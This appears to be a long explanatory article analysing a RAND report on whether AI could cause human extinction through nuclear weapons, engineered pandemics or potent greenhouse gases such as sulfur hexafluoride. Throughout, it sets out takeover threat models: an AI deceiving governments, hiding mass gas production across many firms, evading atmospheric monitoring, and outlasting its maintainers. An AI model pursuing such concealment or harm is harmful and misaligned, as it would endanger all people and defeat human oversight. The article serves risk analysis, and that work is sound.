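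Congress asked the National Academies in 2021 to review the evidence, and they published their study seven weeks after RAND's report. The study does not settle the dispute, because the committee did no modeling of its own and did not estimate the climate effects of any of its scenarios. Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Congress had also limited the request to "non-fallout atmospheric effects".

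The committee explained that the answers vary so much because each step in the process adds to the uncertainty of the steps before it. Researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, and large urban fires of the past may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. A blast wave can put out flames but can also leave smoldering rubble that starts larger fires later. The height of the smoke depends on the size and heat of the fire, which are hard to predict in a city, and nobody knows how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rises.

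The committee recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the launch, the committee asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". That advice is sensible for planning, but the question of extinction is about extreme cases.

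Most of this uncertainty makes extinction look less likely, because Xia's worst case and the attack on 31 cities already assume that most of the soot reaches the upper atmosphere. RAND's finding therefore doesn't depend on Reisner being right. But researchers have mostly simulated wars between countries with military aims, and haven't modeled an attack by someone trying to cause the worst possible nuclear winter.

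### Where people would survive

Survivors would most likely be in the Southern Hemisphere, particularly on islands and coasts. Most targets are in the north, so most of the soot would start there, and the sea cools more slowly than the land. Australia and New Zealand also produce a lot of food for their populations.

The 2023 study *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examined how New Zealand could feed itself with frost-resistant crops. Its scenarios include a war with no nuclear winter and wars that produce different amounts of soot. It assumes that all trade ends, even with Australia, and does not count the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export, which would help for a while.

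An AI trying to cause human extinction could target these refuges too, including New Zealand's cities and ports, and it might follow the war with an engineered disease. But each warhead it sent south would leave one fewer to burn the northern cities that produce most of the soot. It would also have to find the fishing villages of Patagonia and the small islands of the Pacific.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also thought that most nuclear catastrophes would leave survivors. Willis and colleagues report that the median expert gave an 8 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.55 percent chance of extinction by nuclear war. The superforecasters' medians were 4 percent and 0.074 percent. Even the experts, the more worried group, thought catastrophe about 15 times as likely as extinction.

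### A larger arsenal

This reasoning applies to the weapons that exist now. According to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Geist said at RAND's panel discussion on AI and existential risk that today's weapons could probably not cause extinction, but that an arsenal that plausibly could "does appear to be something a country could build if it really wanted to".

Geist's chapter with Moon cites Feld's estimate that 60,000 bombs with a megaton of fission each would cover all the land on Earth with enough fallout to kill everyone except people in good shelters. The United States and the Soviet Union could have built that many. World stockpiles reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, though most had yields far below a megaton. Even 60,000 large bombs might not cause extinction, because some people would be in shelters. But the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought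 that a "doomsday machine", a weapon designed to kill everyone, was physically possible, and Geist and Moon agree that it could be.

The RAND report considers it "vanishingly improbable" that a nuclear arsenal would cause extinction unless somebody had designed it to. Governments want to deter their enemies and survive, so they have had no reason to build such an arsenal. An AI whose goal is extinction would want one, so the finding is much less reassuring about such an AI than about governments.

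The AI would still need people to build the weapons. It might persuade rival governments, without mentioning extinction, that each needed more and bigger bombs to deter the other. But 60,000 megatons of fission is 50 times the total assumed in the table's last column, and governments would find it hard to hide the mines, reactors and factories needed to produce it. China has recently been adding about 100 warheads a year, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and at that rate building the additional 48,000 would take nearly five centuries. The Cold War stockpiles, however, grew from nothing to about 70,000 warheads in roughly four decades.

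## Engineered pathogens: why the authors could not settle the question

The number of warheads limits the damage from a nuclear attack, but a pathogen multiplies in the people it infects. RAND's authors therefore couldn't rule out extinction by calculating how much of the Earth a fixed stock of weapons would cover. They also couldn't show that a pandemic would kill everyone, because some communities would isolate themselves.

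### What an attacker would have to do

According to passages The Sociable quotes from the report, an AI would have to acquire, design, process, weaponize and deploy pathogens to start a pandemic. It would then need to reach isolated groups and exterminate the surviving communities.

Before releasing a pathogen, an attacker can work in secret, choose the time and start again after a failure. Afterwards, billions of people know that something is killing them, and they close borders, avoid strangers and look for treatments.

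Vermeer seems to think the disease itself could be made deadly enough. In Scientific American, he wrote that somebody could probably design a set of pathogens that together would kill almost everyone they infected, and that an AI could ensure they spread quickly around the world. He gives no evidence for this in the article, which is understandable because publishing it could be dangerous. He called the communities that would isolate themselves "the key limitation".

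### The arithmetic of survival

The number of survivors depends on how many people catch the disease and how many of those die:

survivors = *P* × (1 − *i* × *d*)

Here *P* is the world's population, about 8.2 billion, *i* is the share of people who catch the disease, and *d* is the share of infected people who die. By common estimates, the 1918 influenza pandemic infected about a third of the world's population and killed roughly a tenth of those infected. The product of *i* and *d* is then about 3 percent, so about 97 percent of humanity survived.

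An engineered pandemic could be far worse. The table shows how many people would survive for different values of the two shares.

| Share who catch the disease | 90% of them die | 99.99% of them die | All of them die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 billion | 821 million | 820 million |
| 99% | 894 million | 83 million | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 821 million | 1.6 million | 820,000 |
| 100% | 820 million | 820,000 | 0 |

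Vermeer's example of a 99.99 percent lethal pathogen is in the bottom row, where everyone on Earth catches it and about 820,000 people survive. If 1 percent of people are never exposed to the pathogen, at least 82 million survive, however lethal it is.

Suppose an attacker releases a disease that infects 99 percent of humanity and kills 99.99 percent of those infected, leaving 83 million survivors. Making the disease perfectly lethal would lower that only to 82 million. Infecting 99 percent of the people it had missed, at the original death rate, would lower it to 1.6 million. As with a nuclear war, to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors the attacker would have to miss fewer than one person in 1.6 million, even if the disease killed everyone it infected.

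The formula gives equal weight to the share of people a disease reaches and the share of those people it kills, so it doesn't by itself show that isolation is the harder problem for the attacker. A disease that reached everyone but killed only 90 percent would leave 820 million people alive. If Vermeer is right that designers could probably bring lethality close to 100 percent, isolation becomes the main obstacle. Combining several pathogens might help raise lethality, but it wouldn't affect people no pathogen reached.

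The two shares also affect each other. People put up with a mild disease and go to work, but they have strong reason to avoid each other when a disease kills nearly everyone who catches it. A deadlier disease could therefore infect fewer people, if people learn of the danger in time.

Small communities have kept pandemics out. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and the territory recorded no deaths from influenza, while neighboring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Tuvalu, a Pacific state with about 11,000 inhabitants, kept COVID-19 from spreading in the community until late 2022. A population that size would exceed Vermeer's minimum of a few thousand if it alone survived, but it would have to manage without imported food and fuel.

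The people on these islands had warning, however, and nobody was trying to infect them. The authors were considering an AI that would look for such places and try to kill the people there.

### Why the authors left the question open

The authors could neither call extinction likely nor rule it out, because the answer depends on what future machines will be able to do and how people would behave in an unprecedented disaster. Calling it likely would have required a believable way for an AI to find and kill nearly every community that had isolated itself, and ruling it out would have required showing that at least one community large enough to rebuild the species would survive any such attempt.

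The report says a variety of human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in the future. The doubts it raises are mostly about whether such an attack could kill everyone. Vermeer's article goes further and calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat".

The authors assume that an AI would need either human helpers or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world. They also expect that the people maintaining the AI would die as the pandemic spread, so it would have to keep itself running while it pursued the survivors.

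Robots that can do many kinds of physical work would help with both problems. In a separate paper, RAND warns of a "systemic vulnerability" if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people can) is combined with agile, dexterous robots with onboard computers. Such robots could presumably keep working for a while after distant data centers failed. RAND recommends designing them for safety from the start and favoring specialized machines over general ones, but it finds few ways to restrict combinations of abilities without harming economic competitiveness.

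### Could people take the place of robots?

Critics think the report gives too much weight to an AI's need for capable robots, because an AI could hire people or trick them into doing the work. The report does allow for human help, but this is a good objection to any forecast that treats the state of robotics as a safeguard.

Before the pathogen's release, human helpers could do most of what a robot would do. Laboratories and suppliers already work for clients they never meet, and an employee who sees only a small part of a project may not know its purpose. An AI with money and a convincing cover story might not need to recruit anyone who wanted to cause harm.

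Helpers are much less useful against isolated communities. Once the pandemic had spread, strangers would be unwelcome everywhere, and the helpers would know about the disease and might work out who had caused it. Many would be dead or looking after their families. The AI would have to protect the rest from the disease, persuade them to hunt down other survivors, and then kill the helpers too, since they would also be survivors. A few fanatics might agree to hunt survivors, but it is hard to see how an AI could find enough of them in the right places, or keep thousands of ordinary people deceived about what they were doing.

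An AI that already ruled the survivors could order some of them to attack others, but it would first need to gain control of humanity by some other means. If the AI lacks that control, the objection makes a deadly pandemic more plausible but does little to resolve the problem of isolation.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

Researchers can test whether AI helps people do laboratory work, though not whether it could reach every island. AI models already do very well on written tests of biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But a beginner may not know what to ask, or may lack the manual skill to follow the answer.

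Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a randomized trial that tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They assigned 77 people to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were switched off.

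Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modeled virus production, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Subject-matter experts had predicted 27 percent, and superforecasters 12 percent. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. The trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

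The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might instead have made success less likely. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Still, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, which suggests that the models gave some help.

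The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, build a facility or join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in that they could not ask an experienced person for advice and had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because the models were from mid-2025.

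*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that poor advice contributed to the low success rate. It reports a later reanalysis, by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One core task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting past the choice of materials, but only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

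The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41 percent. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

Some biologists think inexperience was never much of a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on would-be attackers' lack of practice.

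The AI in RAND's scenario wouldn't need beginners, because it could seek out trained scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). But there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out.

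### How OpenAI rates its own models

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. It reaches "Critical", the top level, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

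On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organizations, and rated it High, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It has the same parameters as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer biology questions.

The model answered 78.3 percent of the questions correctly on one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. Since a model may be able to answer questions it refuses, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct. That score was 85 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. With this adjustment, the model passed the High threshold on three of four evaluations. OpenAI cautions that such tests don't fully measure a model's ability to cause biological harm.

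Tests of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, come closer to RAND's scenario. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of them. Two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version without the usual safeguards and found it weak at inventing new biological threats. In another test, the model had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including recovering from mistakes, with no human guidance after the start. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on that test would cause concern.

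### Why mass-casualty evidence does not carry over

These trials and ratings concern whether AI could help somebody make a biological weapon. That matters a great deal for preventing an attack that kills thousands or millions of people, but extinction is a much higher threshold. An attack that killed 99 percent of humanity would still leave 82 million people alive.

As an invented example, suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a deadly engineered pandemic from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. If one such pandemic in a million would also reach nearly all the isolated communities, the yearly chance of extinction rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred million. A laboratory trial might help estimate the tenfold increase, but not the one-in-a-million figure, which affects the result just as much.

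For the same reason, the beginners' poor results in 2025 are weak evidence against extinction. Those beginners struggled with particular models, while RAND's authors were asking about a future AI that might direct experts or robots.

In August 2026, RAND published a report on a more immediate danger, biological weapons made with AI's help. The report describes them as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and proposes nine ways to reduce it, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Safeguards that stop an ordinary biological attack before release should also help against an attempt at extinction, because an AI would have to start a pandemic before it could go after the survivors.

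## Greenhouse gases: the scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis

A long-lived greenhouse gas released anywhere on Earth spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two. An island that could keep out a disease by closing its harbor couldn't keep out the heat, so an attacker who could heat the planet enough would not have to hunt for isolated survivors. The RAND researchers accepted that somebody could make the Earth uninhabitable this way, but they were unsure whether an AI would matter to the attempt.

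RAND's researchers named the scenario "malicious geoengineering", according to The Sociable. Geoengineering normally means deliberate interventions meant to lessen climate change, as in Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025), but in this scenario somebody intervenes to make the planet hotter.

### Why ordinary climate change is not enough

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that an AI that only sped up ordinary climate change would not threaten extinction, because people would look for new places to live, even if that meant moving to the poles. Under his strict definition, humanity would not be extinct if a few thousand people settled somewhere they could grow food, however many others died on the way.

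Economic forecasts also suggest that ordinary warming is far from an extinction threat. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a study on the website for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that in most models, average living standards keep rising at plausible levels of warming. Income per person could grow by several hundred percent by the end of the century, though poorer people would bear most of the damage. These models are a poor guide to extreme heat, but it would take much less for a few thousand people to survive than for incomes to keep rising.

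Carbon dioxide is also a weak tool for an attacker. People already emit about 40 billion metric tons of it a year, and Vermeer thinks that making the planet completely uninhabitable would take something "much more potent".

### Gases that trap more heat

Sunlight warms the Earth, and the Earth sends the energy back to space as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases absorb some of that radiation. The planet then takes in more energy than it loses, and it warms until the two balance again. The initial imbalance is the *radiative forcing*, which Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* defines as the difference between incoming and outgoing energy. Scientists measure it in watts per square meter.

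Some industrial gases absorb radiation at wavelengths that water vapor and carbon dioxide mostly let through, so a small amount has a large effect. Power companies use one of them, sulfur hexafluoride, as an insulator in high-voltage equipment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its lifetime as 1,000 years and its hundred-year global warming potential as 24,300 in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*. One ton therefore traps as much heat over a century as 24,300 tons of carbon dioxide. Carbon tetrafluoride is weaker per ton, at 7,380, but lasts 50,000 years.

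The gases' long lifetimes matter as much as their warming strength. About 90 percent of any sulfur hexafluoride released would still be in the air a century later, so the heat would outlast any store of food and most shelters.

### What 300 megatons would do

Vermeer wrote that "a few hundred megatons" of such chemicals would be enough to make everywhere on Earth uninhabitable for people. (A megaton here is a million metric tons of gas, not a measure of explosive power.) His article doesn't specify the gas or the temperature, or show the calculation, but we can roughly check the claim by assuming 300 megatons of sulfur hexafluoride, the gas with the highest global warming potential in the IPCC's table.

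The atmosphere weighs about 5.1 million billion metric tons, so 300 megatons of sulfur hexafluoride would make up 58 billionths of its mass. A molecule of the gas is about five times as heavy as an average molecule of air, so its concentration by number of molecules would be about 11.6 parts per billion.

According to the IPCC, each part per billion of the gas adds 0.567 watts per square meter, so the total forcing is 6.6 watts per square meter. The same IPCC table lists the total heat that a kilogram of the gas traps over a century, which works out to an average of 6.5 watts per square meter. This confirms the arithmetic, but both results rely on the same measurements of the gas.

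To turn forcing into warming, one needs the *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), who wrote the chapter that the table accompanies, put it at 3°C, with a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. A doubling produces a forcing of 3.93 watts per square meter. The eventual warming from the gas is then:

6.6 × 3 / 3.93 ≈ 5°C

With the very likely range of sensitivities, it is between 3.3°C and 8.4°C. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts.

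| Sulfur hexafluoride (megatons) | Concentration (parts per billion) | Forcing (W/m²) | Eventual warming, best estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 3.3°C | 2.2–5.6°C |
| 300 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 5.0°C | 3.3–8.4°C |
| 500 | 19.3 | 10.9 | 8.4°C | 5.6–13.9°C |
| 1,200 | 46.3 | 26.3 | 20.1°C | 13.4–33.4°C |

This warming would add to what people have already caused. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity from 1750 to 2019 added 2.72 watts per square meter. The gas would add 6.6, for a total of 9.3, which would eventually cause about 7°C of warming since 1750. The highest of the five main scenarios in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) reaches about 8.5 watts per square meter in 2100 without any attack. So releasing 300 megatons of sulfur hexafluoride today would produce a climate only somewhat worse than an extreme version of the ordinary warming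 that Vermeer considers survivable.

The oceans would also delay the warming. Forster and colleagues give a lower figure, 1.8°C, for the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, after rising gradually for about 70 years. On that basis, the gas would cause about 3°C of warming in the first several decades and the rest over centuries.

The result is probably also too high. The calculation assumes that doubling the gas always doubles its effect, which is true only of trace amounts. IPCC's *Annex III* gives the concentration of sulfur hexafluoride in parts per trillion. It is now around 12 parts per trillion, and the calculation uses a level about a thousand times higher. At that level the gas would already absorb most of the radiation in its strongest band, so each further ton would have less effect. The bottom row of the table is especially doubtful.

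### How hot the planet would have to get

People cool themselves by sweating, and sweat cools only if it evaporates. The relevant measure is therefore the *wet-bulb temperature*, which combines heat and humidity and is read from a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Skin is normally about 35°C. Once the wet-bulb temperature reaches that level, the body can't lose the heat it produces, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours.

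The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber found in 2010 that some regions would begin to exceed this limit with about 7°C of global warming. At 11°C to 12°C, those regions would include the homes of most people alive today. The true limit may be lower. In experiments at Pennsylvania State University, young, healthy volunteers began to overheat at wet-bulb temperatures of around 31°C in humid conditions. Old people and laborers would be in danger at lower temperatures.

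The 7°C of warming in the calculation would make parts of the tropics deadly outdoors at the worst times of year. Most of the world's land would stay below the limit, and the poles would stay far below it. On the Arctic coast, the wet-bulb temperature seldom rises above 15°C even in summer. Summers there would have to warm by about 20°C before heat alone could kill a healthy person. The Arctic warms faster than the rest of the planet, but mostly in winter.

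Antarctica would need even more warming to become too hot for people. The average midsummer temperature at the South Pole is about −28°C, so 20°C of warming would still leave it below freezing. People couldn't farm there, but they wouldn't die from the heat.

The distant past also suggests that a planet 10°C warmer would have habitable land near the poles. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was, by common estimates, 10°C to 18°C warmer than before the industrial era, and mammals and relatives of the alligator lived on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. This doesn't prove that people would manage, because those animals had millions of years to adapt and didn't depend on crops such as wheat.

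### What could explain the gap

On these numbers, 300 megatons of the strongest gas in the table would cause a global catastrophe but fall well short of making the Earth uninhabitable. RAND may have had good reasons for reaching a different answer, and the simple calculation could be wrong in several places.

"A few hundred" megatons is vague and could mean 500, which gives 8.4°C at the best estimate and almost 14°C at the top of the range. Choosing another gas doesn't help much, since none in the table traps more heat per ton over a century. A mixture would lose less of its effect to saturation, because different gases absorb at different wavelengths, but at best the warming would match the simple calculation.

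Feedbacks could add more warming. Forster and colleagues expect the climate to become more sensitive as it warms, and they can't rule out a sensitivity above 5°C even now. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million, which added roughly 8°C. That concentration corresponds to a forcing of about 8 watts per square meter, and the scenario's gas and existing emissions would together exceed that. If real clouds behave this way, the eventual warming would be closer to 15°C than 7°C. But the simulation covered only a small patch of ocean and air, so it is weak evidence about the whole planet.

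The authors may also have used a lower temperature threshold for "uninhabitable", which would be reasonable. People would starve long before all of Greenland became too hot to survive in, and the collapse of farming might kill everyone at a temperature the human body could stand. But a few thousand people need very little land, and summers in Siberia and northern Canada would become warmer and longer. Anyone arguing that famine would cause extinction would have to show why crops would fail there too.

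The physical threat remains, because the gases exist, they persist, and enough of them would presumably do what Vermeer describes. But the figure of a few hundred megatons looks doubtful, and whether anyone could carry out the plan depends heavily on the amount needed.

### Making that much gas

Vermeer notes that a few hundred megatons is less than the plastic people produce each year, now more than 400 megatons. The comparison makes the task sound easier than it is, because plastic production is one of the largest industries on Earth and took about 70 years to reach its present size, with billions of willing customers.

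Factories make roughly 10,000 metric tons of sulfur hexafluoride a year. At that rate, making 300 megatons would take 30,000 years. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers worldwide once put in refrigerators and spray cans, might be a better comparison. At the peak in the late 1980s, factories made about a million metric tons of CFCs a year, and even at that pace, making 300 megatons would take three centuries.

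The raw material is another limit. Sulfur hexafluoride is 78 percent fluorine by weight, and most industrial fluorine comes from the mineral fluorspar. Making 300 megatons of the gas would require about 480 megatons of fluorspar. The world mines around 9 megatons a year, and known reserves are roughly 300 megatons. Reserves include only what is profitable to mine at current prices, so this isn't an absolute barrier, but the attacker would need to take over and enlarge a worldwide mining industry as well as the chemical one.

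The report says that nobody could cause extinction with greenhouse gases unintentionally, because the scale required would mean hiding the work from observers. CFCs and related gases provide a historical test of this claim, because industry released large amounts of these powerful greenhouse gases for decades without meaning to heat the planet. According to Forster and colleagues, all the halogenated gases (the family that includes CFCs and sulfur hexafluoride) added 0.41 watts per square meter by 2019. The 300 megatons in the calculation would add sixteen times as much. The claim seems right, at least for a world in which governments pay attention to the atmosphere.

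### Monitoring and treaties

Two networks of stations regularly measure dozens of these gases. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs one, and an international group of researchers runs the other.

The networks have already detected a violation of the ban on CFCs. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 metric tons since 2012, although governments reported almost no production. A year later, other researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

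An attacker who released 300 megatons over fifty years would emit 6 million metric tons a year, more than 450 times as much as those factories. Emissions that large would be hard to miss. Still, several years passed between the first illegal emissions and the announcement, and the gas that had escaped by then stayed in the air.

The Sociable describes a version in which an AI stockpiles the chemicals and releases them all at once. Air samples would not reveal gas in a sealed tank, but a leak of just a thousandth of the stockpile would double the concentration of sulfur hexafluoride in the atmosphere, which now contains about 300,000 metric tons of it. The AI would also have to hide the mines, factories and tanks from people, which is why the report lists the ability to conceal its intentions and actions among the requirements.

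Treaties are a weaker obstacle than monitoring. The treaty with the strictest controls on production is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. It limits the production of CFCs and several related groups of gases, and governments later extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which trap heat but don't harm ozone. It does not cover sulfur hexafluoride, the most potent gas in the IPCC's table. That gas fell under the Kyoto Protocol, which regulated six greenhouse gases until the end of 2020, according to the IPCC's *Annex III*. Kyoto limited the total emissions of certain industrialized countries, not how much of any one gas a factory could make.

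People who discovered the attack too late to stop it might still cool the planet. RAND's *Manipulating the Climate*, an account of the institute's earlier work, describes geoengineering in the usual sense as a possible way to curb warming in an emergency. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, so reflecting about 3 percent of that would offset the 6.6 watts from the gas. But reflective particles in the stratosphere fall out within a year or two, while the gas lasts for a millennium. Survivors would have to keep replacing the particles for centuries, possibly against an opponent trying to stop them.

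### What an AI would add

According to The Sociable, the report says an AI in this scenario would need, at minimum, to have the objective of causing extinction, to orchestrate large-scale chemical manufacturing, and to hide its intent, its actions and their effects. But the authors also wrote that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect", so the scenario did not clearly refute their hypothesis.

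The doubt makes sense because a large government could order the factories built itself, and it would already have the legal authority, engineers and secret budgets that an AI would have to steal or persuade people to provide. The obstacles above are all industrial or political rather than scientific puzzles that only a superhuman intelligence could solve, since chemists have known how to make these gases for generations.

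There are two plausible reasons why an AI would be more likely than a government to cause extinction with greenhouse gases. First, no government has a motive, because its own people and leaders would die too, while an AI with different goals might not care and might also be willing to work on a plan that took a century. Second, thousands of companies would have to mine, manufacture and store the gas without anybody adding up the totals, and an AI that managed many of them at once could keep each one's share looking ordinary. Hiding the work would get harder as the quantity grew, so if the plan actually requires 1,200 megatons instead of 300, the AI's ability to coordinate would matter more, but it would be less likely to stay hidden.

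The team had set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone, so it could give the first answer little weight, even though willingness may be the main thing an AI would add to this scenario.

Vermeer's article does not mention the doubt. He wrote that it would be enough for an AI to evade international monitoring and arrange production of the gases, so a reader could easily conclude that the team had found a specifically AI-driven path to extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory made the opposite mistake in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, where its "highly unlikely" summary covers climate change too. The group overlooked the one scenario the report called a true extinction threat, which would have helped its case more than anything it quoted.

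## The four capabilities an AI would need

RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would need the same four capabilities to cause human extinction, whether it used nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases. It would need the objective of causing extinction, control of key machinery, the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection, and the ability to keep operating with nobody left to maintain it. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that unless the AI had all four, its "extinction project would fail".

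If an AI would need all four capabilities to cause human extinction, as he claims, people can prevent it by denying the AI any one of them. But if an AI could do without one of the four, people might wrongly relax because it lacks that one.

### What each capability means

The *objective* is the aim of killing everyone. The report requires it because causing extinction takes enormous effort, and an actor with a more ordinary aim, such as winning a war or making money, would stop long before finishing. An army, for example, stops when the enemy surrenders.

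*Integration with key cyber-physical systems* means control over machinery that runs on software, such as a power grid, a chemical plant or a robot. For pathogens, the authors describe the requirement more broadly as "a robust way of interacting with the physical world", according to The Sociable, and they count human helpers as well as robots.

The ability to *persuade or deceive people and avoid detection* combines two separate skills. The AI must get people to do things for it and keep everyone else from noticing.

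An AI would need to *operate without human maintainers* because computers require electricity, cooling and repairs. The RAND researchers considered a scenario in which an AI uses drones to spread a virus. They argued that once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

The scenarios make different demands on these capabilities:

| Capability | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Greenhouse gases |
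|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | To keep attacking after the war is over | To pursue isolated communities | To make far more gas than any industry could use |
| Control of machinery | Launch or warning systems, unless deceived leaders order the attack | Laboratories at first, then robots or drones | Mines, factories and storage tanks |
| Persuasion and concealment | Possibly only minutes | Until people notice the disease | Probably decades |
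| Operating without maintainers | Until no viable group of survivors is left | Until no viable group of survivors is left | Perhaps not at all |

Each capability also has *risk indicators*, observable signs that an AI is acquiring it. One sign of the objective would be a model that pursues lethal goals in tests without being asked. Companies and governments would be providing the physical control if they let AI run dangerous machinery without a person who can override it. Unexplained purchases or false accounts of what a system has been doing would be signs of concealment. The clearest sign of self-sufficiency would be power stations and robot factories that run for months without staff.

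In other RAND work on warning signs, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) name deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Alvin Moon, the mathematician on Vermeer's team, later worked with Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) on *The Ecology of AI Risk*, a more theoretical paper that derives three indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

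### Whether an AI would really need all four

The Sociable lists the report's requirements for two of the scenarios separately. The pathogen list leaves out persuasion and concealment, and the greenhouse gas list leaves out survival without maintainers, but together the lists include all four capabilities.

A pathogen attack requires some concealment before the release, so that omission may not mean much. The omission in the gas scenario is more important. Vermeer says the AI would need to be self-sufficient because it would have to take further action after society began to collapse. But sulfur hexafluoride stays in the air for about a thousand years, so if an AI had released enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, it could stop working the next day and people would still die. It would need to survive only if people had a good chance of undoing the damage, for example by reflecting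 sunlight, and a collapsing society would struggle to keep that up.

The authors considered the gas scenario the clearest extinction threat of the three, but it is a counterexample to their claim that an AI must be able to outlast the people who maintain it.

**A person supplies the objective.** Suppose a member of a doomsday cult tells an AI to kill everyone, and it tries to. The claim still holds, because the AI now has the objective, even though it came from a person. In a variation, the cultist never reveals the plan. He asks one AI for help with chemistry and another to manage some factories, and neither has any goal beyond doing its job. Only the cultist has the objective, so the claim is true of the whole group carrying out the plot but not of the AIs alone. The report's overall conclusion allows for this, since it says that "an actor" must intend extinction and doesn't specify that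 the actor is a machine.

The second version is a harder problem for anyone who tests AI systems, because a developer could examine both models thoroughly and correctly conclude that neither has a goal of harming people.

**An AI doesn't care whether people live.** People have driven many species extinct without wanting to, by clearing forests for farms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies similar reasoning to AI. It calls a technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. People can live only within a narrow range of conditions, so most large changes to the planet would be bad for them, and an AI would need a reason to avoid making such changes.

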